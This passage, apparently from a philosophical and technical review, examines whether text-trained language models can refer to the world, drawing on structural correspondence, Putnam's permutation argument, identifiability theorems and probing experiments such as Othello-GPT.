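Researchers also disagree about how much tuning changes. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that it mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations much as they were. If so, the same pattern of activity could be about nothing before tuning and about a bridge afterwards. Someone who explains reference by function can accept this, since a lump of tissue that formed by chance wouldn't have the function of a heart even if it were identical to one. In the 2026 post,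 Coelho Mollo and Millière say only that useful states persist through tuning because of the information they carry, which doesn't require tuning to have created them. But anyone who thinks that content should affect what a system does will find it hard to accept that a state could acquire content without any change in its behaviour.

### A matching structure

Another account starts from resemblance. A map represents a town partly because the distances between marks on the paper match the distances between buildings. Williams examines whether this kind of match, called a *structural correspondence*, could give a language model's states content about the world. A structural correspondence pairs each internal state a with a thing in the world f(a), so that a relation R holds between states a and b exactly when a matching relation S holds between f(a) and f(b). R and S can be different kinds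 of relation. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so joint activity corresponds to nearness. Several models of how rats plan a route assume that the brain uses this correspondence.

Language models also contain such matches. For example, the internal states that colour words produce have roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard cites this kind of structure to argue that a model can learn reference from text.

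Structural matches are very easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Suppose three internal states form a sequence that matches the mill, the bridge and the harbour, in order downstream. They match a teapot, the moon and the number seven equally well, because we can pair the states with these things and stipulate a relation that holds from the teapot to the moon, from the moon to seven, and from the teapot to seven. The same construction works for any structure and any collection with enough members. So to claim that *some* relation in the world matches a network's structure is only to claim that the world contains enough things.

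Researchers can avoid this by choosing a real relation, such as "downstream of", before they look for a match. Finding a match is then a genuine discovery, but the choice of relation still comes from the researchers rather than from the network. If the mill was also built first and the harbour last, with the bridge in between, the three states would match their ages as well as their positions.

Putnam went further in 1981 with his *permutation argument*, which shows that even fixing the truth value of every sentence doesn't determine what the words refer to. For example, we could reinterpret "The bridge is closed" so that "the bridge" refers to the clock tower and "the clock tower" refers to the bridge. We would then adjust every predicate to match, so that "is closed" applies to the clock tower if the bridge is closed, to the bridge if the clock tower is closed, and to everything else as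 before. Under this scheme, the sentence is true exactly when it is true under the ordinary one.

The argument works for any way of shuffling things. If π is the shuffle, each name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and each predicate that applied to x now applies to π(x). So

π(x) falls under the new predicate if and only if x fell under the old one,

and the same goes for relations and for longer sentences. Putnam's own example reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, and the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. A model that gave the correct probability to every sentence about the town would therefore still not have fixed, by that alone, whether "the bridge" referred to the bridge or the clock tower.

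The argument applies equally to a person's beliefs, so anyone who uses it to show that a model's states don't refer must explain why people's beliefs do. An obvious reply is that bridges cause people to say "bridge" and clock towers don't. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence, containing the word "cause", which one could reinterpret like the rest. David Lewis and others replied that the causal link itself is supposed to fix reference, not anyone's theory of it. That seems right, since a bridge can cause people to talk about it whether or not they have a theory of causes. But then matching structure isn't enough to fix reference, and a text-trained model has to rely on causal links that pass through other people.

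Williams adds a different kind of constraint, that the system must *exploit* the match. First, processing inside the system must respond to the internal relation. Neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and one could pair their shades with something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the system's success must depend on the match. The activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but even if that activity guides the frog's behaviour, the asteroids have nothing to do with why it catches flies. The same test excludes Newman's teapot and Putnam's clock tower. But if a driver asks whether she can cross the bridge and the answer serves her well, the state of the bridge explains her success.

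Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a language model answered "What is the capital of Poland?", some of its layers added a particular vector to its internal state, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" tended to become "Beijing", though the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams speculates that the model's processing responds to the offset between the positions of a country and its capital in the model's internal space.

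The second part is harder to meet because the model's internal states may match both the text and the world. For example, the word "Warsaw" is related to the word "Poland" in text much as the city is related to the country. The model might use only the match with the text, in which case the match with the world would be a side effect.

Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and almost nobody noticed. "Warsaw" would now be a false answer but still the most likely next word. Outputting it would count as success for a model trained only to predict text, but as failure for a chatbot tuned for truth. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams concludes that what counts as success depends on how developers trained the model. But he thinks that even a model trained only for prediction could use a match between its internal states and the world to make its predictions. To continue a text by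 someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the true capital and then change it to a wrong one.

He proposes an experiment to tell the two matches apart. They differ for countries like Australia and Nigeria, which people probably mention alongside Sydney and Lagos more often than alongside their capitals. A researcher could adjust a model's internal space towards the real capitals, or towards the most frequently mentioned cities, and see which change improves its performance more. Better performance means more accurate next-token probabilities for a purely predictive model, and truer answers for a tuned chatbot.

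A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues comes closest. They moved models' internal states away from those that fitted a city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming its country. Williams has reservations because the researchers scored the models on whether their answers were true, though the models had learned only to predict text. The researchers also didn't test the rival match between the internal states and patterns of words. Until someone does, he leaves open the possibility that text-trained models represent the world.

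### Sense without reference

A model might also have part of what makes up meaning but lack reference. In 1892 the logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the object it refers to, from its *sense*, the way it presents that object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone can learn something from being told that they are the same, because the names differ in sense. Frege compared the reference to the moon seen through a telescope, the sense to the image in the telescope's lens, and a person's private idea to the image on her retina. Anyone can look at the image in the lens, but it isn't the moon. Frege also thought that an expression could have a sense and refer to nothing. "The celestial body most distant from the earth" has a sense, but it is doubtful whether it has a reference.

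Schüle proposes that a language model's vector space resembles Frege's sense because it lies between words and the things they stand for. Frege compared sense to the image in a telescope's lens, which more than one person can observe. The vector space is also open to inspection, and models trained on similar data should form similar spaces. A word's vector depends on its context and contributes to the representation of the whole sentence. Schüle claims only a resemblance, since Frege probably didn't have vectors in mind.

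On this view, the model treats every word as if it occurred in reported speech. Frege held that in "Ann said that the morning star was bright", the words "the morning star" stand for their usual sense and not for Venus. Someone who takes this view could accept that the octopus never learns what "coconut" refers to and still hold that it has learned part of the word's meaning.

Whether a model could have sense without reference depends on what sense is. Michael Dummett took it to be a means of determining the reference, and Gareth Evans denied that a sense could exist without a reference. On Dummett's reading, grasping the sense of "the celestial body most distant from the earth" means knowing what an astronomer would have to look for. A vector's position relative to other vectors doesn't provide this knowledge on its own, because Putnam's shuffle shows that every position stays the same when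 the things the words refer to are swapped. Frege's own empty phrases contain words like "earth" that do refer, whereas a model with sense alone would have only empty words, a case Frege never contemplated. Schüle's comparison therefore works better for the relations between senses than for what makes each sense a way of presenting something.

### Reference and accuracy

Whichever account is right, a model can refer to the world without modelling it accurately. In the wetter of the two worlds described earlier, it rains on 80 per cent of days, but the single reporter's newspaper says "rain" on only 50 per cent. If a word's history is enough for reference, then "rain" refers to rain in a model trained on that newspaper, and the model is badly wrong when it puts the chance of rain at 0.5. The estimate is wrong only because the word refers to rain, since 0.5 would be correct if it referred to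 reports of rain.

One thing can also match another without referring to it. In Putnam's example, an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, but it hasn't drawn him. A random number generator could, by extraordinary luck, print the town's river levels for the whole of next year, and none of the numbers would be about the river. Training is not luck, so a language model is never in quite this position. But if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about function, a model that has only learned to predict text could contain an accurate map of the river valley that doesn't refer to the valley, because the map's states have no function except to predict words.

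A world model, in the sense defined earlier, must be accurate but need not refer to anything. If a hydrologist could forecast floods from a network's activations, she would have found a world model even if nothing in the network referred to the river. Reference also doesn't guarantee a world model, because the network's word "river" could refer to the river even if its activations were no help in forecasting floods.

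## How much of the world the distribution of text determines

A world model has to be accurate, but a system that learns only from text has no reliable way to be accurate about anything the text doesn't determine. Suppose a learner has unlimited text and uses it as well as possible, so that it knows the distribution of text exactly. A hidden quantity, such as how often it rains, is *identifiable* if only one value of it could have produced that distribution. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call identifiability a prerequisite for statistical inference, because no method can reliably estimate a quantity if two of its values produce the same distribution of data.

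In the single-reporter example, the chance of rain is not identifiable, because worlds A and B produce the same newspaper. Articles by other reporters would help identify it, but more articles by the same reporter would not.

### Three reporters in two worlds

Suppose that each town now has three reporters. In world A, where it rains on half of all days, all three are truthful. In world B, where it rains on 80 per cent of days, each writes "rain" on 62.5 per cent of rainy days and "dry" on all other days, and one reporter's mistake on a rainy day doesn't change the chance that another makes one. Each reporter still writes "rain" on half of all days in both worlds, but the reporters agree much less often in world B.

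| Share of days on which | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| A given reporter writes "rain" | 50% | 50% |
| All three write "rain" | 50% | 19.5% |
| All three write "dry" | 50% | 24.2% |
| The reporters disagree | 0% | 56.3% |

In world B, all three reporters write "rain" with probability 0.8 × 0.625³ = 0.195. They all write "dry" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³ = 0.242, because they do so on every dry day and on the few rainy days when all three are wrong. A reader can rule out world A as soon as two reporters disagree.

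Two reporters would be enough to distinguish these two worlds, but not every pair of worlds. Suppose that in a world C it rains on half of all days and each reporter is right three-quarters of the time, whatever the weather. Any two reporters both write "rain" on 31.25 per cent of days, both write "dry" on 31.25 per cent and disagree on the rest, exactly as in world B. A third reporter would distinguish B from C, because all three write "rain" as often as all three write "dry" in world C (21.9 per cent of days each), but they agree on "dry" more often than on "rain" in world B.

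With three reporters, a reader can even calculate the chance of rain without having any candidate worlds in mind. Score each report as 1 for "rain" and 0 for "dry", and subtract that reporter's own average. Let c₁₂ be the average product of the first two reporters' scores, define c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way, and let t be the average product of all three scores. If π is the chance of rain, then

t² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

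Every quantity on the left-hand side can be calculated from the back issues. In world B, each c is 0.0625 and t is −0.0234, so the left-hand side is 2.25. The equation then has two solutions, π = 0.8 and π = 0.2.

### How many independent sources it takes

Allman and colleagues prove a general version of this result, building on a theorem by J. Kruskal about three-way tables. Suppose that the latent state belongs to one of r classes, and that each of p sources makes a two-valued report which is independent of the others given the class. Then the share of each class and the reliability of each source are identifiable, apart from the names of the classes and some exceptional cases, if

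p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two classes take three sources, a thousand classes take 21 and a million take 41. Richer reports reduce the number. If each source chooses among 1,000 words instead of two, five sources are enough for a million classes.

Counting the unknowns and the frequencies available to determine them explains part of this. Three two-valued reports have eight possible combinations, and because the eight frequencies sum to one, seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the chance of rain and, for each reporter, the chance of writing "rain" in each kind of weather. Two reporters provide only three free frequencies for five unknowns. But having at least as many free frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite Goodman's example with three classes and four two-valued reports, which has 15 free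 frequencies and only 14 unknowns but infinitely many solutions.

The exceptional cases include a reporter who writes "rain" or "dry" without looking outside, which leaves only two informative reporters when the theorem needs three. Such cases have probability zero if the unknowns are drawn at random from their whole range. But the habits of real writers aren't drawn at random, and some writers do ignore the facts. The theorem also requires knowing the number of classes in advance, which nobody knows for the world at large.

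A single newspaper can be enough if the world changes slowly. In the flooding town, where a flood lasts into the next day with probability 0.7, yesterday's, today's and tomorrow's issues are independent given the state of the river today, so they can serve as the three reporters. By a theorem in the same paper, the frequencies of runs of three consecutive issues determine both the flood probabilities and the editor's habits, again apart from names and exceptions. The single weather reporter is one of the exceptions, because each day's weather in that example is independent of the day before. A perfect predictor of the flooding town's newspaper would therefore have all the information it needs to work out how the river behaves, though it might never do so.

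### Names for the classes, and writers who copy

The equation for world B had two solutions because it does not determine which class is which. Statisticians call this *label swapping*. A reader of the three newspapers can work out that the town is in one condition on 80 per cent of days and in another on 20 per cent, and that everyone writes "dry" in the rarer condition. To conclude that the common condition is rain, the reader has to assume that reporters write "rain" more often when it is raining. If people in the town used the two words the other way round, the same newspapers could come from a place where it rained on 20 per cent of days.

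The hidden class in the theorem is any condition that makes the reports statistically independent once it is known, and it need not be the weather. Suppose that in world B the second and third reporters stop looking outside and copy the first. The three newspapers then always agree and print "rain" on half of all days, which is exactly what a reader sees in world A. The hidden class that the reader recovers is then what the first reporter wrote.

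Occasional copying can mislead without being obvious. If the second and third reporters copy the first on half of all days, picked at random, and work independently on the rest, the equation gives a 55 per cent chance of rain instead of 80 per cent. The reports still fit the assumption of independence perfectly, because three reporters give as many unknowns as frequencies, which leaves no way to test the assumption. A fourth reporter would give 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, so copying could show up as a poor fit.

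What text determines about an event depends less on how much people have written about it than on how many of them learned about it independently. If a thousand websites copy a story from one news agency, they provide roughly one report of the event. Shared errors, such as a town's mistaken belief that its bridge is Roman, also make reports less independent. A perfect learner could treat copying as another hidden cause, but it would need more independent sources to identify that cause.

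### What tests reveal about code

Three reporters can agree or disagree about the weather because they use the same words for it, but a text-only learner also has to work out the language. Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests might reveal what Java code means, and Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) study this possibility mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagine a program that can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any piece of code. The answers are always correct, so they help far more than real unit tests would. The program must turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

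This is possible in a language where an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as 2+6 does in arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues call such languages *strongly transparent*. The first program goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, and checks whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's place in the order as the representation. For 2+6 and for 4+4 the first match is 8, so both get the same representation. The search always ends, because in the worst case the expression matches itself. The program groups expressions by value but, like the classes of weather, the groups have no names, and nothing connects the place of the string "8" with eight of anything.

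Most programming languages aren't transparent, because the same variable can have different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each language contains, for every whole number n, a program with a function leq() that returns True if n is less than M. Suppose M is infinite. Whenever the program that builds the representation asks whether leq() equals True for some n, the answer is yes. At some point it must stop asking and produce its representation. If the largest n it asked about was 5,000, it would have received the same answers, and produced the same representation, in the language where M is 5,001. But the two languages differ for every n above 5,000, so the representation must be wrong for one of them.

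The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The complete set of answers determines M, because any two values of M give different answers for some n. A learner that guessed "infinite" until it met a counterexample would eventually settle on the right value, but it could never be certain that it had, and neither could a person who read the same tests and had no other information about M. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, a number of questions proportional to the logarithm of that limit is enough, or about 20 for a limit of a million. Their definition also allows no errors, and they ask how a probabilistic one would change the results.

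They make no firm claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code. In their model, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text. But the value of the word "that", said while pointing, depends on something outside the text, and asking whether two expressions in a text have the same value wouldn't reveal what that thing is.

### Which sentences follow from which

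A year later, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, also led by Merrill, reached a more hopeful result by making assumptions about why people write what they do. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. A language model has access only to the probabilities of texts, averaged over all the situations writers believe they are in. The paper shows that these averages can still reveal entailment.

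The simplest proof assumes that speakers pick sentences at random from those they think true. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be pouring, drizzling or dry. When it pours, a speaker can say "It is pouring" or "It is raining". When it drizzles, only "It is raining" is true, and when it is dry, only "It is dry" is true. A speaker who says two sentences will say "It is pouring. It is raining." with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, and will repeat "It is pouring" with the same probability. But the speaker will repeat "It is raining" with probability 5/12, and will say "It is raining. It is pouring." with probability only 1/12. In general, for such speakers, x entails y exactly when they are as likely to follow x with y as to repeat x.

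Real people don't choose among truths at random. The paper's main theorem concerns speakers who weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it, in the spirit of the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the speaker stops. After x, a sentence that x entails tells the listener nothing new. It is then exactly as pointless as saying y twice, and only its cost affects how likely it is compared with stopping. A sentence that adds something is more likely than that.

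This theorem assumes that listeners take in everything the first time. The paper acknowledges that real speakers repeat themselves in case they were misheard or misunderstood. Writers also explain and summarize, and "It is pouring, so it is certainly raining" is normal in an argument. If speakers and writers do this often enough, an entailed sentence becomes more likely than an unrelated one, which reverses the difference the test relies on. Someone with a correct theory of redundancy might still be able to infer entailment from the probabilities, but would need a different formula.

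Another obstacle is the amount of text required. The paper estimates that, with raw frequencies, the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to work for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula uses the probability of y being said twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare in real text that a model could estimate its probability badly with little increase in loss. In a simulation with three possible situations, seven utterances and up to ten million texts, the test separated entailed from non-entailed pairs to some extent, and it worked better with a simple language model than with raw frequencies.

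The paper also has a much more general theorem without the assumptions about speakers. Any relation between the meanings of sentences can be recovered from the distribution of text if, whenever two accounts of the meanings differ, some text is more probable under one than under the other. This condition amounts to identifiability. The paper treats it as uncontroversial because meaning affects what people say, but an effect on speech doesn't guarantee identifiability, as the example of the single unreliable reporter shows.

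Even a complete table of entailments would leave much about the world undetermined. The speakers in these proofs say what they believe, so "It is pouring" would entail "It is raining" even in text written by townspeople who were always wrong about the weather. The table would show how possible situations relate to one another, but not how often each occurs.

### What a single remark leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell ask about intended meaning, which is what Bender and Koller cared about most. Let M be what a speaker means, U the utterance and C the context. H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, for someone who has only the utterance, measured in bits. It splits into two parts:

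H(M|U) = H(M|U, C) + I(M; C|U).

H(M|U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who shares the context, and is small when communication works. I(M; C|U) is the information that the context adds about the meaning. For example, one of the paper's artificial languages has ten equally likely meanings, and the listener can always find the right one by shifting the symbol by a number that the context supplies, as in a simple cipher. The symbol alone leaves all ten meanings equally likely.

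If there are |M| possible meanings, no system that has only the utterance can find the right one with a probability p greater than

1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty, at most one bit, about whether the guess is right. For the cipher language the limit is 10 per cent, which is pure chance. The bound holds for any amount of training, because it concerns the information in the utterance and not the skill of the reader.

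To test it on real language, Cheng and Cotterell used Mandarin, where speakers often leave out a pronoun that the situation makes obvious. After dinner, someone can ask "have chewing gum?" and mean "do you have chewing gum?" The test used about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, each with one pronoun, either spoken or omitted. Speakers omitted it in 20.3 per cent of the lines. Cheng and Cotterell estimated that the highest possible accuracy in identifying the pronoun among 12 possibilities was about 94 per cent. A crude rule that copies the pronoun when it is there and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85 per cent of the time. Probes of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did not do much better than the rule.

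The estimated ceiling seems to treat each line as one of only 13 forms, the 12 pronouns and the omission. If so, it leaves out any clues in the rest of the line, and a predictor that used them could in principle exceed it. The models' failure to beat the crude rule by much is more informative than the ceiling, though the paper notes that larger models might do better.

In the colour experiment, a speaker saw three coloured chips and described one so that a partner could pick it out. A model had to locate the colour from the description alone, to within 0.2 on a scale where each of three dimensions runs from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 70 per cent, and every model scored below it. The human partners had an easier task, because "darkish red" can be enough to pick out one of three visible chips even though it covers a range of colours.

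These results limit what anyone, even a fluent speaker, can recover from an isolated remark. A native speaker of Mandarin who finds "have chewing gum?" on a scrap of paper doesn't know who was meant to have it, but that doesn't mean she failed to learn Mandarin. The paper argues that a system can't learn what it can't represent. But knowing a language means knowing what a sentence would mean in each context, and someone can know that without knowing which context a particular speaker was in.

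The paper also counts the earlier conversation as part of the context, so the bound describes a reader who doesn't have it. A language model usually does. If T is the earlier text and S is everything else about the situation, the contribution of context divides again:

I(M; C|U) = I(M; T|U) + I(M; S|U, T).

A model that has read the conversation so far lacks only S. For a subtitle, S may include a great deal, because the audience can see who is looking at whom. A person reading a novel has almost nothing in S that the model lacks, apart from general experience. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work.

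A reader can also be certain about overall frequencies while uncertain about single cases. When all three reporters in world B write "dry", there is still a 17 per cent chance that it rained, and no reader can get a better estimate from that day's papers. With enough back issues and the right labels, the same reader knows exactly how often it rains and how often each reporter is wrong.

### Matching words to pictures

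The missing labels might come from the pattern itself. Someone who has a map of a country with the names removed can usually restore them from a list of distances between its cities, because few cities have the same distances to all the others. In the same way, a word's similarities to other words might match only one thing's similarities to other things. The matching problem is to find the pairing σ that makes

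Σ A(i, j) × B(σ(i), σ(j))

as large as possible, where A(i, j) is the similarity of words i and j, and B is the similarity of the things σ pairs with them. For ten words there are about 3.6 million pairings, which a computer can check one by one. Newman's objection that any structure matches something has less force here, because researchers measure both sets of similarities before they compare them, and the match can fail.

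The method fails when a pattern is symmetrical. If the days of the week formed a perfect ring, with each day most similar to its neighbours, 14 different pairings of words with days would fit equally well. Søgaard, who thinks a model can learn from text what words refer to, imagines a radio that learns the pattern of colour words from talk programmes and has a camera with a single pixel. If that pattern matches the pattern of the colours the camera detects, and the colours aren't all equally far apart, the radio can work out which colour each word names even if nobody ever names a colour in front of the camera.

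*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews the evidence that systems trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings arrive at similar patterns. For the question of labels, it matters whether the researchers used known pairs, such as a picture of a lemon with the word "lemon", to find the match. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some pairs and asked it to match two new words with two new images. Søgaard used a few pairs to fit a linear map from an image model's vectors to a language model's, then tested it on other images with about 79,000 words to choose from. Lample and colleagues matched the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary, and Schnaus and colleagues matched words and images without any known pairs.

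| Study | Matched | Known pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aho and colleagues | Words and images | 21 or 83 | About 80% or 90% right (chance 50%) |
| Søgaard | Words and images | A few | Right word among the nearest 100 for 68% of images |
| Lample and colleagues | Words in two languages | None | As good as methods with a dictionary, or better, for some common language pairs |
| Schnaus and colleagues | Ten kinds of image and their names | None | 51.1% of images classified correctly (chance 10%) |

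Many of the other studies in the review also use known pairs, but less visibly. Researchers take the same list of items, compute a table of similarities for each system and check whether the two tables correlate. Ramidi and Scharp group these comparisons with unsupervised methods because nobody fits a mapping. But researchers need to know which items belong together to put the rows of both tables in the same order. A high correlation shows that the true pairing fits well, but a false pairing might fit nearly as well. Some correlations are also low. When He and colleagues compared word vectors with brain activity in people listening to stories, the correlations averaged 0.057 for one kind of vector and 0.086 for another.

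Unsupervised translation matches one language with another, so someone who knew neither language would end up with two matched vocabularies and no idea what either was about. The experiment by Schnaus and colleagues bears most directly on labels, because it matches words to pictures without using any paired examples. In a smaller test on ten classes, where they could check every possible pairing, they matched up to 100 per cent correctly. However, the researchers had chosen the ten names and the ten kinds of image, so they knew that a complete match existed. A learner with the whole vocabulary would also have to discover which words have pictures, and could not check every possible pairing. The result is evidence that the pattern of words carries a good deal of information about which word goes with which familiar kind of thing, but not yet evidence that the pattern determines the matches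 for a whole language.

### Why the patterns might agree

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only shadows of real things. As Ramidi and Scharp set it out, the argument treats the world as a series of events. For any two events a and b, the quantity log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Certain training methods push a network to arrange its vectors to reproduce these quantities. If each event always produces a distinct word and a distinct image, the quantities are the same for words, images and events. With unlimited data and capacity, networks trained on words and networks trained on images would then arrive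 at the same arrangement, differing at most by a rotation.

The argument therefore assumes that an observation reveals the event completely, which is the opposite of partial observability. When observations are incomplete, their patterns differ from those of the events. In the flooding town, floods on two consecutive days are 2.8 times as common as they would be if the days were independent. Closure notices on two consecutive days are only 1.8 times as common, because the notices track the floods imperfectly. A network trained on notices would learn the weaker pattern, and one trained on footage from a camera above the river would learn something nearer the stronger one. The two might still be similar enough to match. But the convergence argument assumes that observations lose no information about events, so it doesn't show that text reveals the world behind it.

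Huh and his co-authors also give reasons to expect more convergence as networks grow. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find a shared solution, and training favours simple solutions. Ramidi and Scharp accept considerable evidence that networks' representations are becoming more aligned. They separate this from two claims that often accompany it, that the shared pattern is accurate and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality, and they reject the second.

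Ramidi and Scharp's best example is dragons. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese equivalent is close to "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The patterns agree even though there are no dragons. They attribute the agreement to the people who produce both the words and the pictures. Following Søgaard, they argue that words which occur together tend to refer to things that occur together in human experience. Someone describing a hike will mention mountains, trails and camping, and people also photograph mountains, trails and tents. If both patterns come from what people notice and care about, words and pictures aren't independent sources of evidence about the world, but their agreement is still good evidence about what people experience, and often about the world too.

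Ramidi and Scharp also raise the possibility that the methods create some of the agreement. Many systems normalise their vectors and measure similarity in the same way, which could make unlike data look alike. Schnaus and colleagues matched individual items, which is harder to explain this way than a general resemblance, because shared methods would not pair pictures with the right names.

They also suggest how Bender and Koller's octopus could learn what "coconut" refers to. Given a camera, it could learn how images relate to one another, try different ways of matching that pattern to the islanders' words, and eventually produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. This would work only if its pictures and the islanders' messages covered enough of the same subjects. A camera on the seabed would record fish and rocks, while the islanders write about ropes and bears. The images would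 not need captions, but the octopus would no longer be learning from text alone.

Text is itself part of the world, and a text-only learner observes it directly. The learner receives the commas, repeated words and numbered lists that people write about when they discuss punctuation, style or counting. It could therefore check what words such as "comma" and "twice" refer to, and these might serve as a few known pairs for matching other words to things. It is unclear whether such a small set, limited to features of text, would help with "rain" or "coconut". Aho and colleagues' learner did well with 21 known concepts, but children learn those concepts early, and the learner had images for all the others.

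## What experiments find inside text-trained models

Identifiability results apply to a perfect learner with unlimited text. A real network is imperfect and trained on limited text, so it may fail to learn things that its text determines. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained networks for signs that they represent the world the text describes, and have changed the task to see what the networks can still do. Many of these experiments use a small artificial world with a known state, such as a board game.

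### Reading a network and changing it

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and revises that list in a series of layers. The simplest kind of probe, a *linear* probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers find the weights from examples with known answers, then test the probe on new examples. They often report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

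A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in some form. But researchers train the probe on the correct answers, and it may learn something from them that the network lacks. Suppose a network learns to predict the single reporter's newspaper, which looks the same in worlds A and B, and researchers probe it for the chance that it rained today. After the report "dry", the correct answer is 0 in world A and 0.6 in world B. The probe only has to detect the word "dry" and output the number given in its training examples. It would be perfectly accurate with either set of answers, on the same network, so its accuracy couldn't show that the network contains either world's weather statistics.

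Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on a network with random parameters, shuffling the answers, or holding back a whole category of examples for the test. They can also keep the probe simple, so that it can't do much calculation of its own.

None of these checks shows that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations until the probe gives a different reading, then seeing whether the network's output changes to match. Suppose they change the activations so that the probe's reading goes from "normal" to "flood", and the network then gives a closure notice a higher probability. The activations evidently affect the prediction, but they might carry only the information that a closure notice is likely, since changing that would have the same effect.

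### Belief states in a three-state process

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Adam Shai and four co-authors tested whether a transformer retains everything that helps predict the whole future. They trained a small transformer on sequences of the letters A, B and C generated by a hidden Markov model with three latent states. A belief about the current state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, the beliefs given by Bayes' rule form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the final layer to these beliefs, and the resulting points closely matched the fractal.

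The match improved gradually during training, so the network's design alone did not produce it. The match also remained when the researchers fitted the map to a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they kept the fractal's points but shuffled which input each one went with, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

Their second process produces two random digits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor needs the first to work out the third. The council's secret vote had the same property. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. A network that retained only those probabilities would have merged these states. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between belief states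 (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched the differences in next-digit probabilities (0.31). The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers, because the final layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token.

The network therefore encoded more than a forecast of the next token, but a predictive state also contains more than that. In the flooding town, the chance of a notice tomorrow is 0.18 plus 0.48 times the belief that there is a flood today. A linear probe trained on correct beliefs would learn to reverse this sum and convert a 0.59 chance of a notice back into a 0.86 belief in a flood, so it would succeed whichever number the network encoded. The probabilities of future observations are always weighted sums of the belief state, and whenever that calculation can be reversed, a linear probe can't distinguish the two kinds of state.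 The experiment is good evidence that next-token training can produce a full predictive state in a small system, but it can't show that the network's states represent the hidden process rather than the upcoming letters.

### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is placed.

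Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network received no information that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

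They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares when applied to the trained network, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained one. A probe with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares in the trained network's best layer, but about 26 per cent in an untrained network. The probe was equally powerful in both cases, so the difference must come from what the network had learned.

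The researchers also altered the network's activations in 1,000 positions until the probe's reading of one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The intervention worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

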